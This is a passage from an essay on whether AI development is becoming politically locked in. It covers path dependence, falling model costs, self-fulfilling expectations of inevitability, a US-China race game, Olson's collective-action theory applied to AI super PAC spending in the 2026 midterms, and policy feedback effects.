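The two industries look the same in year 4, but the government could have limited the one that gains strength in any year up to year 2. Each year of delay after that widens the gap by 10. The government falls 15 short every year against the industry that was always strong, so waiting makes that limit no harder to adopt. Delay may still be harmful, because people can suffer from the technology in the meantime. But in this case, supporters of a limit would do better to build up the government's capacity, or to have a bill ready for an election or accident that raises it, than to rush out a weak rule for fear that it will soon be too late.

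The EU's farm budget shows that a policy can persist even if resistance to changing it doesn't grow. Under two treaty rules described by Kay, the EU had to pay whatever its agreed farm policies cost and balance its budget. Guaranteed prices encouraged farmers to produce more, and from the late 1970s the cost threatened the EU's finances. The two rules survived, in large part because changing them required the agreement of every member state. That requirement was a serious obstacle from the beginning and didn't depend on a growing group of defenders.

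AI probably combines both patterns. *Why do we need social singularity?* traces the industry's influence back to the internet boom, when government research money and tax relief helped build a powerful technology sector whose companies and entrepreneurs later funded firms such as OpenAI. Some of the resistance to limits on AI is therefore older than the buildout and would exist without it. The debts, leases and supplier contracts date from the past few years and are still growing, and the case for urgency depends on them.

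Even the newer part may not last, because chips wear out or become obsolete within years. But an article on the economic-history site EH.net, also titled *Path Dependence*, explains why replacing equipment does not always end lock-in. None of the early nineteenth-century equipment built to the standard railway gauge is still in use, but the gauge survives because new wheels have to fit the old track and new track has to fit the old wheels. AI companies likewise install new chips to work with their existing buildings, power lines and software. If they replace only a few parts at a time, stopping may always be expensive.

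### Cheaper models and new competitors

The strongest evidence that AI lock-in is overstated is that the same level of performance from an AI model costs much less than it did a few years ago.

The falling cost of using a model to reach a fixed standard weakens commercial lock-in. A company that alone offered some capability last year may face rivals this year that offer it for almost nothing. But this decline does not include the cost of training the next frontier model, and the largest companies are spending more than ever to stay at the frontier.

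Market leadership has changed as well. When OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023, it clearly led its competitors. As of December 2026, the strongest public models come from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. In Arthur's model an early lead eventually becomes unbeatable, and OpenAI's has not, so lock-in to a single developer looks weak. But this is little evidence about whether governments can still adopt limits, since rivals may all oppose the same pause.

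Open-weight models give customers another way to avoid dependence on the leading developers. The best of them are Chinese and trail the strongest closed models by some months. Customers can accept that gap for many ordinary tasks, which limits what the leading developers can charge. But the competition may also help American companies defend favorable policies at home, since they can argue that stricter treatment would let China take the market.

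How easily users can switch is harder to judge. Someone who only chats with an AI model can open a rival's app in a minute, but a business may have to rewrite its instructions for the model, retest its software and retrain staff. Where switching is easy, commercial lock-in is weak, and a regulator would meet less resistance to withdrawing a dangerous model.

None of this evidence bears much on whether governments can repeal policies that favor AI, such as tax breaks for data centers. A county that depends on a data center's taxes has the same reason to defend it whichever company's models run there.

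Falling AI costs can make limits on AI harder to enforce, even if political resistance to those limits stays the same. If the cost of using AI for a given task fell tenfold each year, a task that costs $1,000 today would cost $1 in three years. If that task were finding weaknesses in other people's computer systems, a rule that at first had to cover a few well-funded users would soon have to cover almost anyone. And once a developer has published a model's weights, no government can recall every copy.

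This argument for acting early does well on the three tests, even though it does not depend on lobbying. The mechanism is the spread of cheap models. A given capability becomes harder to control as more people acquire it, and a rule would have been easier to enforce while only a few companies had it. The argument applies most clearly to limits on dangerous uses and on the release of model weights. It applies less to a limit on training the largest models, as long as that training still requires data centers too large to hide.

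Falling costs may also make developers more resistant to a pause. If competition keeps lowering the price of what today's models can do, a developer cannot rely on those models to pay for its data centers for long. It needs a better model to sell, and a pause would stop it from building one.

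## Expectations that AI is inevitable, and how they can make themselves true

One of Arthur's sources of increasing returns, adaptive expectations, needs only a forecast of what others will do, which people help to make true by acting on it. Someone who invests in AI because everyone else seems about to do so makes it slightly more likely that everyone else will. (Economists who study inflation use the same phrase for something different, the habit of predicting future prices from past ones.)

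The idea resembles the self-fulfilling prophecy, which the American sociologist Robert K. Merton described in 1948. In his best-known example, customers hear a false rumor that a sound bank is about to fail and rush to withdraw their money, causing it to fail. *Why do we need social singularity?* uses the example to argue that people's reactions to AI will depend on what they believe it is, as well as on what it does. Merton's prophecy starts out false, but an adaptive expectation may be correct from the start. If AI transforms the economy, the outcome alone won't show whether the forecasters were right all along or right only because so many people acted on the forecast.

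In the 1990s, the sociologists of technology Harro van Lente and Arie Rip argued that a promise about a technology becomes a requirement once enough people accept it. Researchers, firms and ministries then expect one another to deliver, and a laboratory that ignores the promise has to explain why. In a 2006 review, Mads Borup and colleagues described how expectations attract money and allies to a technology, and how disappointment can later damage the field that made the promise.

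### How a forecast becomes a reason to invest

For AI, the loop begins when people, often those who want to build the technology, forecast that it will transform the economy. *Tracing the Techno-Supremacy Doctrine* (2025) analyzes the writing of AI executives. One text presents AI as the culmination of thousands of years of discovery and promises prosperity for everyone. According to the study, this combination helps justify immense investment.

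Once companies have spent money on a forecast about AI, other people treat the spending as evidence for it. A pension fund manager who can't judge an AI model may reason that Google and Microsoft would not spend so much on a fantasy. But if Microsoft is spending partly because Google is, its budget adds less evidence than an independent decision would.

Others then act on the forecast. A rival raises its own budget, a utility plans a power plant, a student chooses machine learning over chemistry, and a government writes an AI strategy. These decisions are sensible if the forecast is right, and they make it more likely to come true.

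Meanwhile the alternatives, such as a competing line of research or a limit on AI, can lose money and advocates. Suppose 60 of 100 legislators would like a limit, but each will risk a fight with the industry only if they expect the bill to pass. The bill gets 60 votes if they all expect it to pass, but if they all expect it to fail, nobody speaks up and it fails. Their opinion of the limit is the same in both cases, so a bill's failure is poor evidence that legislators did not want it.

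The comparison with the bank is imperfect because fear alone can ruin a bank, while investors' confidence can fund chips but can't make anyone pay for what the chips produce. *Governing Artificial Intelligence as a Macro Socio-Technical Regime* describes how expected productivity feeds back into finance, and points out that investors are exposed if the returns do not arrive in time. This loop can speed up a technology that works, but it probably can't keep one that doesn't work going for more than a few years.

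### Three claims inside one word

People who call AI inevitable may mean that somebody will build it, that no government can stop it, or that their listener would waste time by resisting it. Each claim needs its own evidence.

To show that somebody will build a given kind of AI, a forecaster needs evidence that it is technically possible and that several developers could build it independently. The date also matters, because a limit that delayed the technology by ten years would be consistent with a forecast that it will arrive eventually, yet that delay might be the limit's whole purpose.

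Whether governments can stop AI depends on enforcement. The evidence includes whether inspectors can find large data centers, how few companies make the necessary chips, and how well countries have kept comparable agreements. It also depends on whether governments act alone or together. Congress cannot forbid a Chinese company to train a model, but that is little evidence of what Washington and Beijing could do jointly. *Why do we need social singularity?* borrows a metaphor from the historian Alex Roland, in which an invention opens a door and people still decide whether to walk through it.

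The claim that resistance is futile requires evidence about the people being told not to resist, including their goals. In 2023, Hollywood's screenwriters won contract terms on how studios could use AI without having to stop AI itself. A county can refuse a data center even if the company then builds it elsewhere. People with local goals can succeed even if the other two claims are true.

Speakers often offer evidence that someone will build more capable AI, then invite the listener to accept that a treaty could not be enforced. Better models are good evidence for the first claim but almost no evidence for the second. *The Stories We Govern By* (2025) finds that accounts of AI as an unstoppable force come not only from the industry but also from people worried about human extinction, who want centralized control, and from some critical scholars, who see reform as futile.

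### "If we stop, China will not"

The usual argument that no government can stop AI is that its rivals would keep developing it. *An AI race for strategic advantage* (Cave and ÓhÉigeartaigh, 2018) distinguishes the risks of talking about a race from the risks of being in one. Game theory helps show when talking about a race can cause one.

In the table, the United States and China each choose whether to limit frontier AI or to race. Each cell gives the American payoff first and the Chinese payoff second. Higher is better, and the numbers are invented. *T* is a country's payoff when it races and the other limits frontier AI.

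| | China limits | China races |
|---|---|---|
| **United States limits** | 4, 4 | 0, *T* |
| **United States races** | *T*, 0 | 2, 2 |

If *T* is 3, each country's best choice depends on what it expects of the other. A country that expects its rival to limit does better by limiting too, since 4 is more than 3. A country that expects its rival to race does better by racing, since 2 is more than 0. Both prefer the top left corner, but mutual suspicion can keep them in the bottom right.

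How much trust would they need? Let *q* be the probability, in American eyes, that China limits. Limiting is then worth 4*q* to the United States and racing is worth 3*q* + 2(1 − *q*). Limiting is better when

4*q* > *q* + 2, or *q* > 2/3.

A government that saw a 50% chance of its rivals holding back would race. If an agreement raised that estimate to 80%, the government would not race, even though the payoffs were the same.

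If *T* is 5, racing is better whatever the other side does, because it yields 5 rather than 4 if the other side limits, and 2 rather than 0 if the other side races. Expectations therefore make no difference, and an agreement has to change the payoffs. An expected penalty of 2 for racing while the other side limits would lower *T* to 3. Trust could then be enough for both sides to limit, because a side that expects the other to limit would get 4 by limiting and only 3 by racing.

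The value of *T* depends largely on what a country thinks it would win. If the leader in AI gains lasting military superiority, *T* is high. If the greatest danger is that developers lose control of their own systems, a country that races alone may harm itself, and *T* is low. But both governments have to believe that *T* is low to avoid a race. If only one believes that *T* is 5, it will race, and the other will race in response.

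The argument about China also depends on limiting alone being worse than racing together. That may be true of a pause, but it probably isn't true of a duty to report safety tests, which costs a company little. If the payoff for limiting alone were 3 instead of 0 and *T* were also 3, each country would do better to adopt the limit whatever the other did.

Building trust is harder than it looks from the table. The game theorist Robert Aumann pointed out in 1990 that a player who intends to break an agreement of this kind still gains if the other side keeps it. A country that plans to race gets 3 if its rival limits and only 2 if its rival races, so it would sign anyway. *US-China perspectives on extreme AI risks and global governance* (2024) quotes a Chinese government initiative from 2023 that supports UN discussions of an international AI institution and a testing system based on levels of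 risk. Such statements are some evidence of China's intentions, but a country that planned to race could easily make them too. Admitting inspectors would be stronger evidence, because a country that meant to cheat would have much more to lose by it.

The table leaves out third countries and treats each government as a single decision-maker. It still shows that "China will race" is not enough to settle the argument, since China might be racing because it expects America to.

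### Evidence about the narratives

Talk of a race has been common in AI policy for years. *The Ethics of AI Ethics* (2019), an evaluation of ethics guidelines, argued that the race, whether real or only a story, makes precaution and cooperation less likely. Chatham House (2023), the British foreign-policy institute, listed the race among the dominant assumptions in AI policy and warned that many such assumptions had become entrenched despite growing evidence against them.

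The most detailed study of lawmakers is Leach (2026), *Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI*, which examines six hearings that a US Senate subcommittee held in 2023 and 2024, with 21 witnesses and 15 hours of testimony. Most of the participants represented the technology industry, and a recurring theme was that AI is inevitable. Leach finds this theme in testimony from William Dally, the chief scientist of the chipmaker Nvidia, and in remarks about pauses by the subcommittee's chairman, Senator Richard Blumenthal. The study shows that the idea came up at the hearings, but it can't show that any senator would have supported a pause without it.

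The AI Now Institute, an advocacy group that wants stricter rules, goes further and links these narratives to the retreat from AI regulation in the United States and Europe. It also mentions a new administration in Washington and a shift to the right in European elections, either of which could have produced much of the retreat by itself.

*Governing Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports a survey in seven countries that included a conjoint experiment. Respondents judged invented policies whose features varied at random, which let researchers estimate how much each feature mattered. Respondents in China preferred national regulation, those in the United States showed no clear preference between national and international rules, and those in the other five countries favored international ones. If the race argument had persuaded most Americans that international limits are hopeless, one might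 expect them to reject international rules, but they did not. This evidence is indirect, because the experiment did not vary whether people heard that argument.

People can also expect AI to spread without welcoming it. *Human Purpose in Peril* (Rainie and Anderson, 2026) reports a May 2026 Elon University poll of US adults. In it, 18% said AI already heavily influenced their daily routine, another 45% expected it to within five years, and 16% thought it would never affect them significantly. Yet 64% agreed that AI would undermine people's sense of purpose by replacing them in most tasks.

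None of these studies measures whether hearing that AI is inevitable makes people give up on limiting it. Researchers could test this directly by showing a random half of respondents a text saying that nobody can stop AI, then asking all respondents whether they support a particular limit and whether they would do anything to help it pass. The second question matters more, because fatalism might stop people from acting without changing their opinions.

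### Whose expectations count

The people building AI expect much more of it than the public does. *The AI expectations gap* (Sacher, Cotter and colleagues, 2026) compared US adults with the staff of Anthropic, which published the survey. It found that 91% of staff and 39% of the public expect AI to be able to make a Nobel-level discovery by 2030. More than half of staff expect it to be able to do at least 80% of their current work by then, compared with 5% of US workers.

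*2030년까지 AI의 발전 기대에 대한 차이 연구* (박정환, 2026), a Korean summary of the survey, describes its method. The polling company Morning Consult questioned 10,980 adults from an online panel in August 2026 and weighted the answers to match the population. Anthropic polled 1,334 of its own staff. When the researchers fed the answers into Anthropic's economic model, the median implied US growth in 2030 was 5.4% for the public and 17.1% for employees. Depending on the question, 12–21% of the public answered "don't know". The researchers excluded those answers, so the percentages describe people willing to make a forecast.

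Borup and colleagues noted that people who work closely on a technology are often more cautious about its promise than people further away. Anthropic's staff show the opposite pattern. They may know something the public doesn't, because they use the most capable models every day. They also chose to work at an AI company, and when they predict what AI will do by 2030, they are partly predicting their own work.

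The expectations of a few thousand people affect investment far more than everyone else's do. Staff at AI companies decide what to build, and executives and lenders decide how much to spend on it. The survey did not ask investors, whose beliefs probably matter most. Public expectations matter mainly at elections, and voters who do not expect drastic change by 2030 have little reason to demand a limit before then. This gap in expectations could let the industry build for several years before many voters think a limit is urgent.

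This may not last. When Morning Consult asked 7,613 adults the same questions in September, the share expecting a Nobel-level discovery by 2030 had risen from 39% to 44%. Sacher and colleagues found that in both groups, people who expect AI to do more of their own work also expect higher unemployment. If the public comes to share the staff's view of AI's abilities, it may well become more worried about jobs.

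The survey asked what AI would be able to do, not whether anyone could stop it. An employee could confidently predict a Nobel-level discovery by 2030 and still think governments could prevent it.

### When expectations turn

Expectations can reverse much faster than physical assets. A company needs years to build a data center and its power supply, but investors can change their minds in an afternoon. The loop then runs backward. Falling share prices make it more expensive to raise money, companies cut their plans, and rivals take the cuts as proof that the forecast was wrong. Merton's example of a self-fulfilling prophecy was also a collapse. Data centers already in operation could still keep running.

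This makes expectations a less durable source of lock-in than 30-year leases. But companies signed the leases because of those expectations. If those expectations fade, the companies will still owe the rent, and may fight even harder against any rule that reduces their income.

A forecast can also defeat itself by frightening people. *Why do we need social singularity?* gives the example of Marx, whose prediction of class conflict inspired workers' movements but also helped their opponents organize. Predictions that AI will take most jobs may work the same way. Anthropic (2026) surveyed nearly 52,000 Americans in late 2025 and found that 64% feared job losses from AI, the most common fear in every state. *Americans expect a jobless AI boom* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports an October 2026 survey of more than 7,300 US adults that put public sentiment about AI at 42 out of 100. Respondents expected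 AI to speed up economic growth but not to create jobs.

When an executive tells investors that AI will soon replace most office workers, the workers hear it too. Investors may respond by buying shares. The workers' response depends on whether they think AI can still be limited, because frightened people who believe nobody can stop it have little reason to organize.

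## Concentrated interests against a diffuse public

Someone can want a limit on AI, believe that governments could adopt one, and still do nothing about it. The American economist Mancur Olson explained why in *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965). A safety rule benefits everyone it protects, including people who did nothing to get it adopted. Each of them can leave the work to the others, so it may never get done. Companies that want to block the rule face the same temptation, but there are few of them and each has much more to lose. Olson's theory is the main support for the lock-in argument's second premise, that those who gain from AI investment are better organized than those who lose from it.

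### When one member will pay for everyone

In Olson's theory, a member of a group will pay for the group's whole goal alone if

*V* > *C*,

where *V* is what that member gains from success and *C* is the full cost of achieving it.

Suppose an AI rule would cost one firm $10 billion and be worth $1,000 to each of 100 million households. Whichever side paid for a $100 million campaign would decide whether the rule passed.

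| | The firm | The households |
|---|---|---|
| Total stake | $10 billion | $100 billion |
| Stake per member (*V*) | $10 billion | $1,000 |
| Cost of the campaign (*C*) | $100 million | $100 million |
| Would one member pay for it all? | Yes, *V* is 100 times *C* | No, *C* is 100,000 times *V* |

Together, the households have ten times as much at stake as the firm, and a dollar from each would cover the cost of the campaign. But one household's dollar pays for only a hundred-millionth of it. If the chance of success rises in proportion to the money spent, the household's expected return on that dollar is a thousandth of a cent.

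Real campaigns can fail, but the firm should still spend the $100 million if doing so raises its chance of winning by more than 1 percentage point. If the households could act together, their threshold would be only 0.1 points. They therefore have good reason to fund a campaign that the firm would consider a waste of money, but they won't fund it. If the same $100 billion were split equally among fewer than 1,000 people, each would gain enough from a win to pay for the whole campaign.

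Olson called a group privileged if at least one member would pay the whole cost of what the group wants. He called it latent if it is so large that nobody notices whether any one member contributes. Intermediate groups have no member who would pay alone, but they are small enough for members to watch one another and strike a bargain. A latent group can still organize if it offers members something that outsiders don't get. American farm bureaus, for example, sold their members insurance and lobbied with the proceeds.

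Many people also give money to causes that will never repay them, which Olson's theory explains poorly. In a 1983 study of American interest groups, the political scientist Jack Walker found that most citizen groups had started with money from a foundation, a rich individual or another patron. One wealthy donor who cares about AI risk can do for a latent group what the firm in the example does for itself.

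### Developers, investors, users and everyone else

The leading AI developers and chip makers look like a privileged group because there are few of them and a severe limit could cost any one of them far more than a national campaign would. Among investors, a venture capital firm with billions of dollars in AI companies has reason to pay for a campaign by itself, but someone whose pension fund holds a few shares of Nvidia does not.

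People exposed to AI's risks are a latent group that includes nearly everyone, but parts of it are much easier to organize. Hollywood's screenwriters already had a union when they bargained over AI, and neighbors of a proposed data center can meet in person.

More than a billion people use AI, and they are a latent group too. Few would lose much under most limits on AI, since even a pause would leave them with today's models. But an AI company can reach its users at almost no cost, so it can organize them even though they could not organize themselves. In 2015 Uber used its app to rally New York riders against a proposed cap on its cars, and the city shelved the plan but imposed a cap three years later. In March 2024 TikTok prompted its users to call Congress about a bill that would force its sale or ban it, and the House passed the bill 352 to 65.

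Pepper Culpepper and Kathleen Thelen argue in *Are We All Amazon Primed?* (2020) that politicians are wary of regulating a convenient service when its customers are attached to it, but that this protection fades once people think about the company as citizens rather than as customers. AI's users may already be thinking this way. In a March 2026 NBC News poll, reported in *Anthropic and OpenAI waged a $27 million proxy war* (Rogelberg, 2026), 57% of voters said AI's risks outweigh its benefits, and many of them presumably use it. For now, users look like they might oppose the withdrawal of a particular product, but they give the industry little help against other limits.

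### Influence without lobbying, and the effect of attention

Business can also influence governments without organizing. In *Politics and Markets* (1977), the political scientist Charles Lindblom pointed out that companies decide how much to invest, while voters blame officials when the economy does badly. An official who expects a rule to drive investment away may drop it without being lobbied. Political scientists call this structural power. It avoids Olson's problem because each company that invests less after a new rule is acting in its own interest.

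AI companies' structural power should be greatest before construction begins, because they can't move a finished data center. It also depends on voters wanting the investment. In the October 2026 survey that Berkowitz reported, Americans expected AI to bring growth without jobs, so the threat of losing that growth may not worry many officials. Structural power is hard to measure, because officials who propose no limits may fear losing investment or may never have wanted limits.

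Culpepper's *Quiet Politics and Business Power* (2011) examines the rules on hostile takeovers in France, Germany, the Netherlands and Japan. Managers usually got the rules they preferred, whichever party governed, as long as few voters were paying attention. Politicians had little to gain by mastering a technical subject and tended to defer to the managers, who knew it well. But executive pay angered voters, which gave politicians a reason to act against business. If Culpepper is right, the AI industry's money and expertise should have the most influence on rules that few voters know about.

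### Two networks of AI money

The 2026 US midterms tested both theories. Much of the money went through super PACs, committees that can raise and spend unlimited sums on elections if they don't coordinate with candidates.

Leading the Future, the largest AI political network, wants light regulation and a single national rulebook that overrides state laws. It launched in August 2025 with about $100 million, according to *AI super PACs' biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026). The venture capitalists Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz gave $25 million each. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife Anna gave another $25 million, according to *The AI factions* (Gage, 2026), a guide to the groups active in AI politics. These three gifts total $75 million, and Olson would expect a privileged group to fund a campaign this way, through a few large gifts.

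Public First started months later to oppose Leading the Future. It wants binding rules for the companies that build frontier AI, and it supports candidates from both parties. Anthropic gave $40 million to Public First's nonprofit arm. Michigan Public's *An AI proxy war could reshape Congress* (2026) reports that when Anthropic announced the first $20 million in February, it said it did not want to "sit on the sidelines" while others made AI policy. Sledge's *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (2026) reports that Anthropic stipulated that its money could not go to elections. Public First's super PACs therefore relied on other donors, including Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, who gave $1 million.

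Both networks accept some safeguards. They disagree most about whether a federal standard should override state laws.

### The primary in New York's 12th District

The biggest fight was in the Democratic primary for a safe seat in Manhattan. Alex Bores, a state assemblyman, had sponsored the RAISE Act, an AI safety law that New York's governor signed in December 2025. Leading the Future spent about $8 million to defeat him. Three opposing PACs spent nearly $19 million to help him, according to the Arizona Capitol Times (2026).

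Bores came a close second in June. The winner, Micah Lasher, had also campaigned on AI safety and, as Rogelberg notes, promised much the same regulation. He told the two AI companies on election night, "I won't be taking my cues from either of you."

Leading the Future's target lost, but the network gained no ally. It may not have caused the loss, since observers expected Lasher to win and the former mayor Michael Bloomberg had put $10 million behind him. An AI policy advocate quoted in Axios' *AI money finds resistance on the campaign trail* (2026) found it telling that the network did not celebrate.

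The campaign may have been aimed at other politicians. Adam Kovacevich, who runs a technology trade group, told Rogelberg that such spending is partly a signal. Leading the Future wanted legislators to know that it would punish anyone who pushed AI rules without consulting the industry. But a legislator who watched this race would also have seen more than twice as much money spent to protect the sponsor of such a rule.

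### The retreat to safe seats

The two networks spent $50.7 million in the primaries, by Sledge's count, and then became much more cautious. By late October, only 5% of their direct spending had gone to contested general-election races. Leading the Future spent about $10 million in the general election, mostly on seats its candidates were almost certain to win.

Leading the Future could have spent more. It held $31 million in July, according to Axios' *Pro-AI super PAC keeps $31M ready for the midterms* (2026), and finished the campaign with just over $20 million. Campaign finance observers told Sledge that the networks had noticed how unpopular AI had become. Another possibility is that Leading the Future did not want to offend whichever party was about to control Congress.

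White (2026), in *A crypto and AI money guide to election night*, describes spending on safe seats as a way to buy or reward loyalty and to raise a PAC's success rate. Election results show the effect on success rates. PaidForPolitics' *AI & data centers* calculates that, in races with a declared result, 69% of the general-election money spent by supporters of lighter regulation backed winners. According to Gage, however, Leading the Future lost all three competitive general-election races it entered.

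The cryptocurrency industry is a larger example. Callander had cited its 2024 spending as a warning about AI, and the AI networks copied the model of its main super PAC, Fairshake. In *How crypto and AI lost the midterms*, White (2026) reports that in 2026 Fairshake backed the winner in all 74 races where its candidate was the favorite, but in only 10 of 18 competitive ones. About half of its $154.5 million went to losers. White thinks these PACs get much of their influence in Congress from lawmakers' fear of them, and that lawmakers now have less to fear.

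Leading the Future's largest competitive bet in the general election was Darline Graham, the Republican candidate for the Senate in South Carolina. Her opponent, Annie Andrews, called her "Data Center Darline" and won. President Trump had put Graham in the seat after her brother, Senator Lindsey Graham, died. *South Carolina rejects the senator Trump hand-picked* (Gioino, 2026) reports that she ran about 10 points behind her party's candidate for governor. A statewide swing to the Democrats can't explain that gap, because both Republicans were on the same ballot. Voters may have objected to the data centers, the AI money, the appointment or Graham herself.

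### Why the totals differ

Newspapers, trackers and advocacy groups published very different totals for AI spending in the midterms. Their counts differ mainly in which groups they include.

| Count | Total | What it includes |
|---|---|---|
| White | $79 million | AI super PACs in 68 House and Senate seats, to November 3 |
| Gage | $72.3 million | $27.9 million from the side that wants lighter rules and $44.4 million from the side that wants stronger ones, to November 6 |
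| PaidForPolitics | $62.8 million | $36.0 million from Leading the Future's network and $26.8 million from Public First's, to November 11 |

PaidForPolitics has the lowest total because it covers only the two main networks. Gage also includes other supporters of stronger rules, such as You Can Push Back, a super PAC funded by the cryptocurrency billionaire Chris Larsen, and Guardrails Alliance, whose donors include AI workers and teachers' unions.

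This does not explain why Gage's figure for the side that wants lighter rules is about $8 million lower than PaidForPolitics's. PaidForPolitics divides its $36.0 million into $27.9 million spent supporting candidates and $8.2 million spent opposing one, Bores. Gage's figure is also $27.9 million, so it may leave out the spending against Bores, though the match could be a coincidence. Adding $8.2 million to Gage's total would bring it to $80.5 million, close to White's.

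The often-quoted $250 million combines AI money with $170.5 million from crypto. Larger figures may describe money raised instead of money spent. In April, Leading the Future said that it and its affiliates had raised more than $140 million, according to Axios' *AI influence network takes shape as cash piles up* (2026). Its main committee spends on candidates only through a Democratic arm, Think Big, and a Republican one, American Mission, so adding its transfers to the arms' spending would count the same dollars twice.

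Estimates of the New York race run from $21 million to $27 million, partly because the higher figures include Public First's allies. Those for South Carolina vary more:

- PaidForPolitics attributes $2.3 million to American Mission alone.
- Gage gives $3.2 million from federal filings.
- White (2026), in *Crypto and AI’s $250 million election goes sideways*, gives nearly $4.1 million, including Graham's primary runoff.
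- Stan gives $4.8 million for two PACs.

Sources disagree on how many competitive races Leading the Future entered. Hashim (2026), in *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy*, counts only one, in South Carolina. Gage adds House races in Montana and North Carolina, but White records the network's North Carolina money as primary spending.

None of these differences changes the outcome in the competitive races, but they do affect which side appears to have spent more. Supporters of lighter rules spent more if only the two main networks count. When allied groups are included, supporters of stronger rules spent more, with $44.4 million against at most $36.0 million. Olson's theory would not predict the second result, and wealthy patrons explain much of it.

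### What a Democratic landslide hides

*What the 'Blue Wave' in the 2026 U.S. midterm election means* (Franzen, 2026) reports that Democrats won both chambers of Congress. They flipped more than 40 House seats and won Senate races in states as Republican as Kansas. In a year like that, money spent on Democrats was likely to look better spent than money spent on Republicans.

Public First's results show this most clearly, because the network backed candidates of both parties for the same reason. Gage lists nine of its candidates. All four Democrats won, but of the five Republicans, only Senator Pete Ricketts of Nebraska did. If support for AI safety or Public First's money had decided these races, party should have mattered less.

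Two groups that want stronger rules, Tomorrow Together and Guardrails Alliance, have an even more impressive record. All ten candidates they targeted lost, though nine of them were Republicans. The two lists total 11 names because Senator Jon Husted of Ohio is on both.

Surveys don't establish how much AI mattered in the 2026 midterms. Before the New York primary, Blue Rose Research found that AI had risen in importance faster than any other issue but still ranked 29th out of 39. In an NBC exit poll in November, 56% of voters called AI and data centers a crucial or major factor in their vote. Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026) point out in *US Midterms Favor Candidates Backing AI Regulation* that more voters said the same of other issues, including corruption and the cost of living. Chow (2026) argues in *How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms* that opposition to data centers helped shape key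 races. Hashim doubts that AI decided many votes outside local contests. Voters who reject a data center in a ballot measure may still choose a senator based on other issues.

Researchers could compare candidates who received AI money with similar ones who did not. But PACs choose candidates partly because they expect them to win, and three competitive races are too few to correct for that.

Primaries are better evidence, because everyone on the ballot belongs to the same party. The AI and crypto industries spent nearly $20 million on Democratic primaries in Illinois in March and "lost often", according to an Associated Press report published by Fortune (2026). Leading the Future did better in Texas, where its Republican arm spent about $372,000 on an advertisement for Chris Gober, who won his primary. The advertisement called Gober a "MAGA warrior" and never explicitly mentioned AI, according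 to the Texas Tribune (2026). If the network had thought AI was popular, it would have had good reason to mention it. The choice fits Culpepper's theory, since a campaign that doesn't mention AI gives voters less reason to think about it.

### A divided industry

Olson's theory concerns groups whose members want the same thing. AI companies and their executives wanted different things on the questions these two networks fought over, and they paid to defeat one another. Even people at the same company backed opposing sides. OpenAI's president helped fund Leading the Future, while some OpenAI staff gave to Dream NYC, an ally of Public First.

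One explanation is that the people behind Public First are sincere. Anthropic's founders left OpenAI in early 2021 over disagreements about safety. The company gave tentative support to an amended version of California's SB 1047, an early attempt to regulate advanced AI, and later endorsed other state bills. People who believe frontier AI could be catastrophic have a reason to want rules that bind every developer.

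The other explanation is that Anthropic wants rules that suit it. A testing law would add little cost for a developer that already tests its models thoroughly, while a smaller rival might struggle to comply. Leading the Future's supporters make this argument when they say regulation entrenches established companies. In Rogelberg's account, a patchwork of state laws also favors Anthropic, while a slow Congress favors Leading the Future.

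Support for a rule that is good for both safety and the company could come from sincerity or self-interest. A rule that would hurt Anthropic more than its competitors, such as a strict cap on the capabilities of the most advanced models, would be a better test. Supporting the cap would be strong evidence of sincerity, but opposing it would be weaker evidence of self-interest, because Anthropic could honestly believe that it would let less careful developers catch up. The two motives can also coexist, and donors within the same network may have different ones.

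The split affects lock-in whatever the motives behind it. It reduces resistance to mild limits, such as reporting duties and safety tests, because some of the industry's money now supports the politicians who propose them. It is much less likely to reduce resistance to a pause, which could bring the two sides back together.

### Money and votes

The midterms support Olson's account of who can organize. A few donors built a national political operation within months, and they could easily do so again. But the industry struggled to turn that money into votes once the public was paying attention. Stan reports that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said in October that AI money in politics was clearly not working.

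Hashim expects strong legislation on frontier AI in 2027. Culpepper's theory suggests that the industry will do much better lobbying Congress over the wording of any such bill than it did at the polls. Voters may insist that Congress do something, but few will follow an argument over which models a law should cover or who may inspect them. Leading the Future still has more than $20 million and says it is preparing for 2028.

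## How government support for AI creates its own defenders

Federal officials helped start the American farm bureaus that sold insurance and lobbied with the proceeds. Olson even wrote that "the Farm Bureau was created by the government." Government support for AI could similarly strengthen groups that then defend the industry. But people who defend a subsidy may not mind a limit on frontier AI, so it matters what each program gives its supporters a reason to protect.

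### Resources and beliefs

In *When Effect Becomes Cause*, Pierson (1993) describes two ways a policy can change later politics. Resource effects come from the money, organization or access the policy gives people and the incentives it creates. Interpretive effects come from what the policy leads people to believe about their interests, whom to credit or blame, and what is possible. Both kinds can affect interest groups, officials or the general public.

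Social Security, the US public pension program enacted in 1935, shows resource effects on beneficiaries, interest groups and administrators. Older Americans had benefits to protect, and a lobby, AARP, grew up alongside the programs that served them. AARP gave people a private reason to join by offering insurance to fill the gaps in Medicare, the public health insurance that Congress added in 1965. Social Security's administrators became experts on pensions, protected the program from cuts during the Second World War and later lobbied to expand it.

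Social Security's financing tied the general public to the program. Since 1939, workers' contributions have paid for the pensions of people already retired. A switch to private accounts would make one generation pay twice, once for its parents' pensions and once for its own. Pierson thinks this put privatization out of reach for President Reagan. Britain had no mature program of this kind, and Margaret Thatcher's government moved much of the country's pension provision into private hands.

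Social Security had interpretive effects too. Workers who had paid contributions felt they had earned their pensions. But Pierson is cautious about such effects, because people can draw opposite lessons from the same policy, as Americans did from the Vietnam War. A researcher also has to show that a belief changed what people did, since people may have adopted the belief afterward to justify their actions.

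### Five families of mechanism

Later researchers have sorted these effects into five families. Each can also work in reverse and weaken a policy's support.

| Family | How support builds | What strengthens it | What weakens it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Economic returns | People invest on the assumption that the policy will last | Large, long-lived investments; years in which to make them | Cheap alternatives; adoption in a recession, when few people invest |
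| Sociopolitical | Beneficiaries organize, or the public likes the results | Concentrated benefits; a friendly party in power | Concentrated losses; a split among supporters |
| Informational and interpretive | People come to see the policy as normal or deserved | Officials too busy to reconsider it; recipients with a good reputation | A scandal or accident; rival experts with a workable alternative |
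| Fiscal | The policy has its own source of money | A dedicated tax that covers the cost | Fast-growing costs; tight budgets |
| State capacity | An agency runs the policy well and argues for it | Clear tasks that suit the agency's skills | Turf battles; visible failures |

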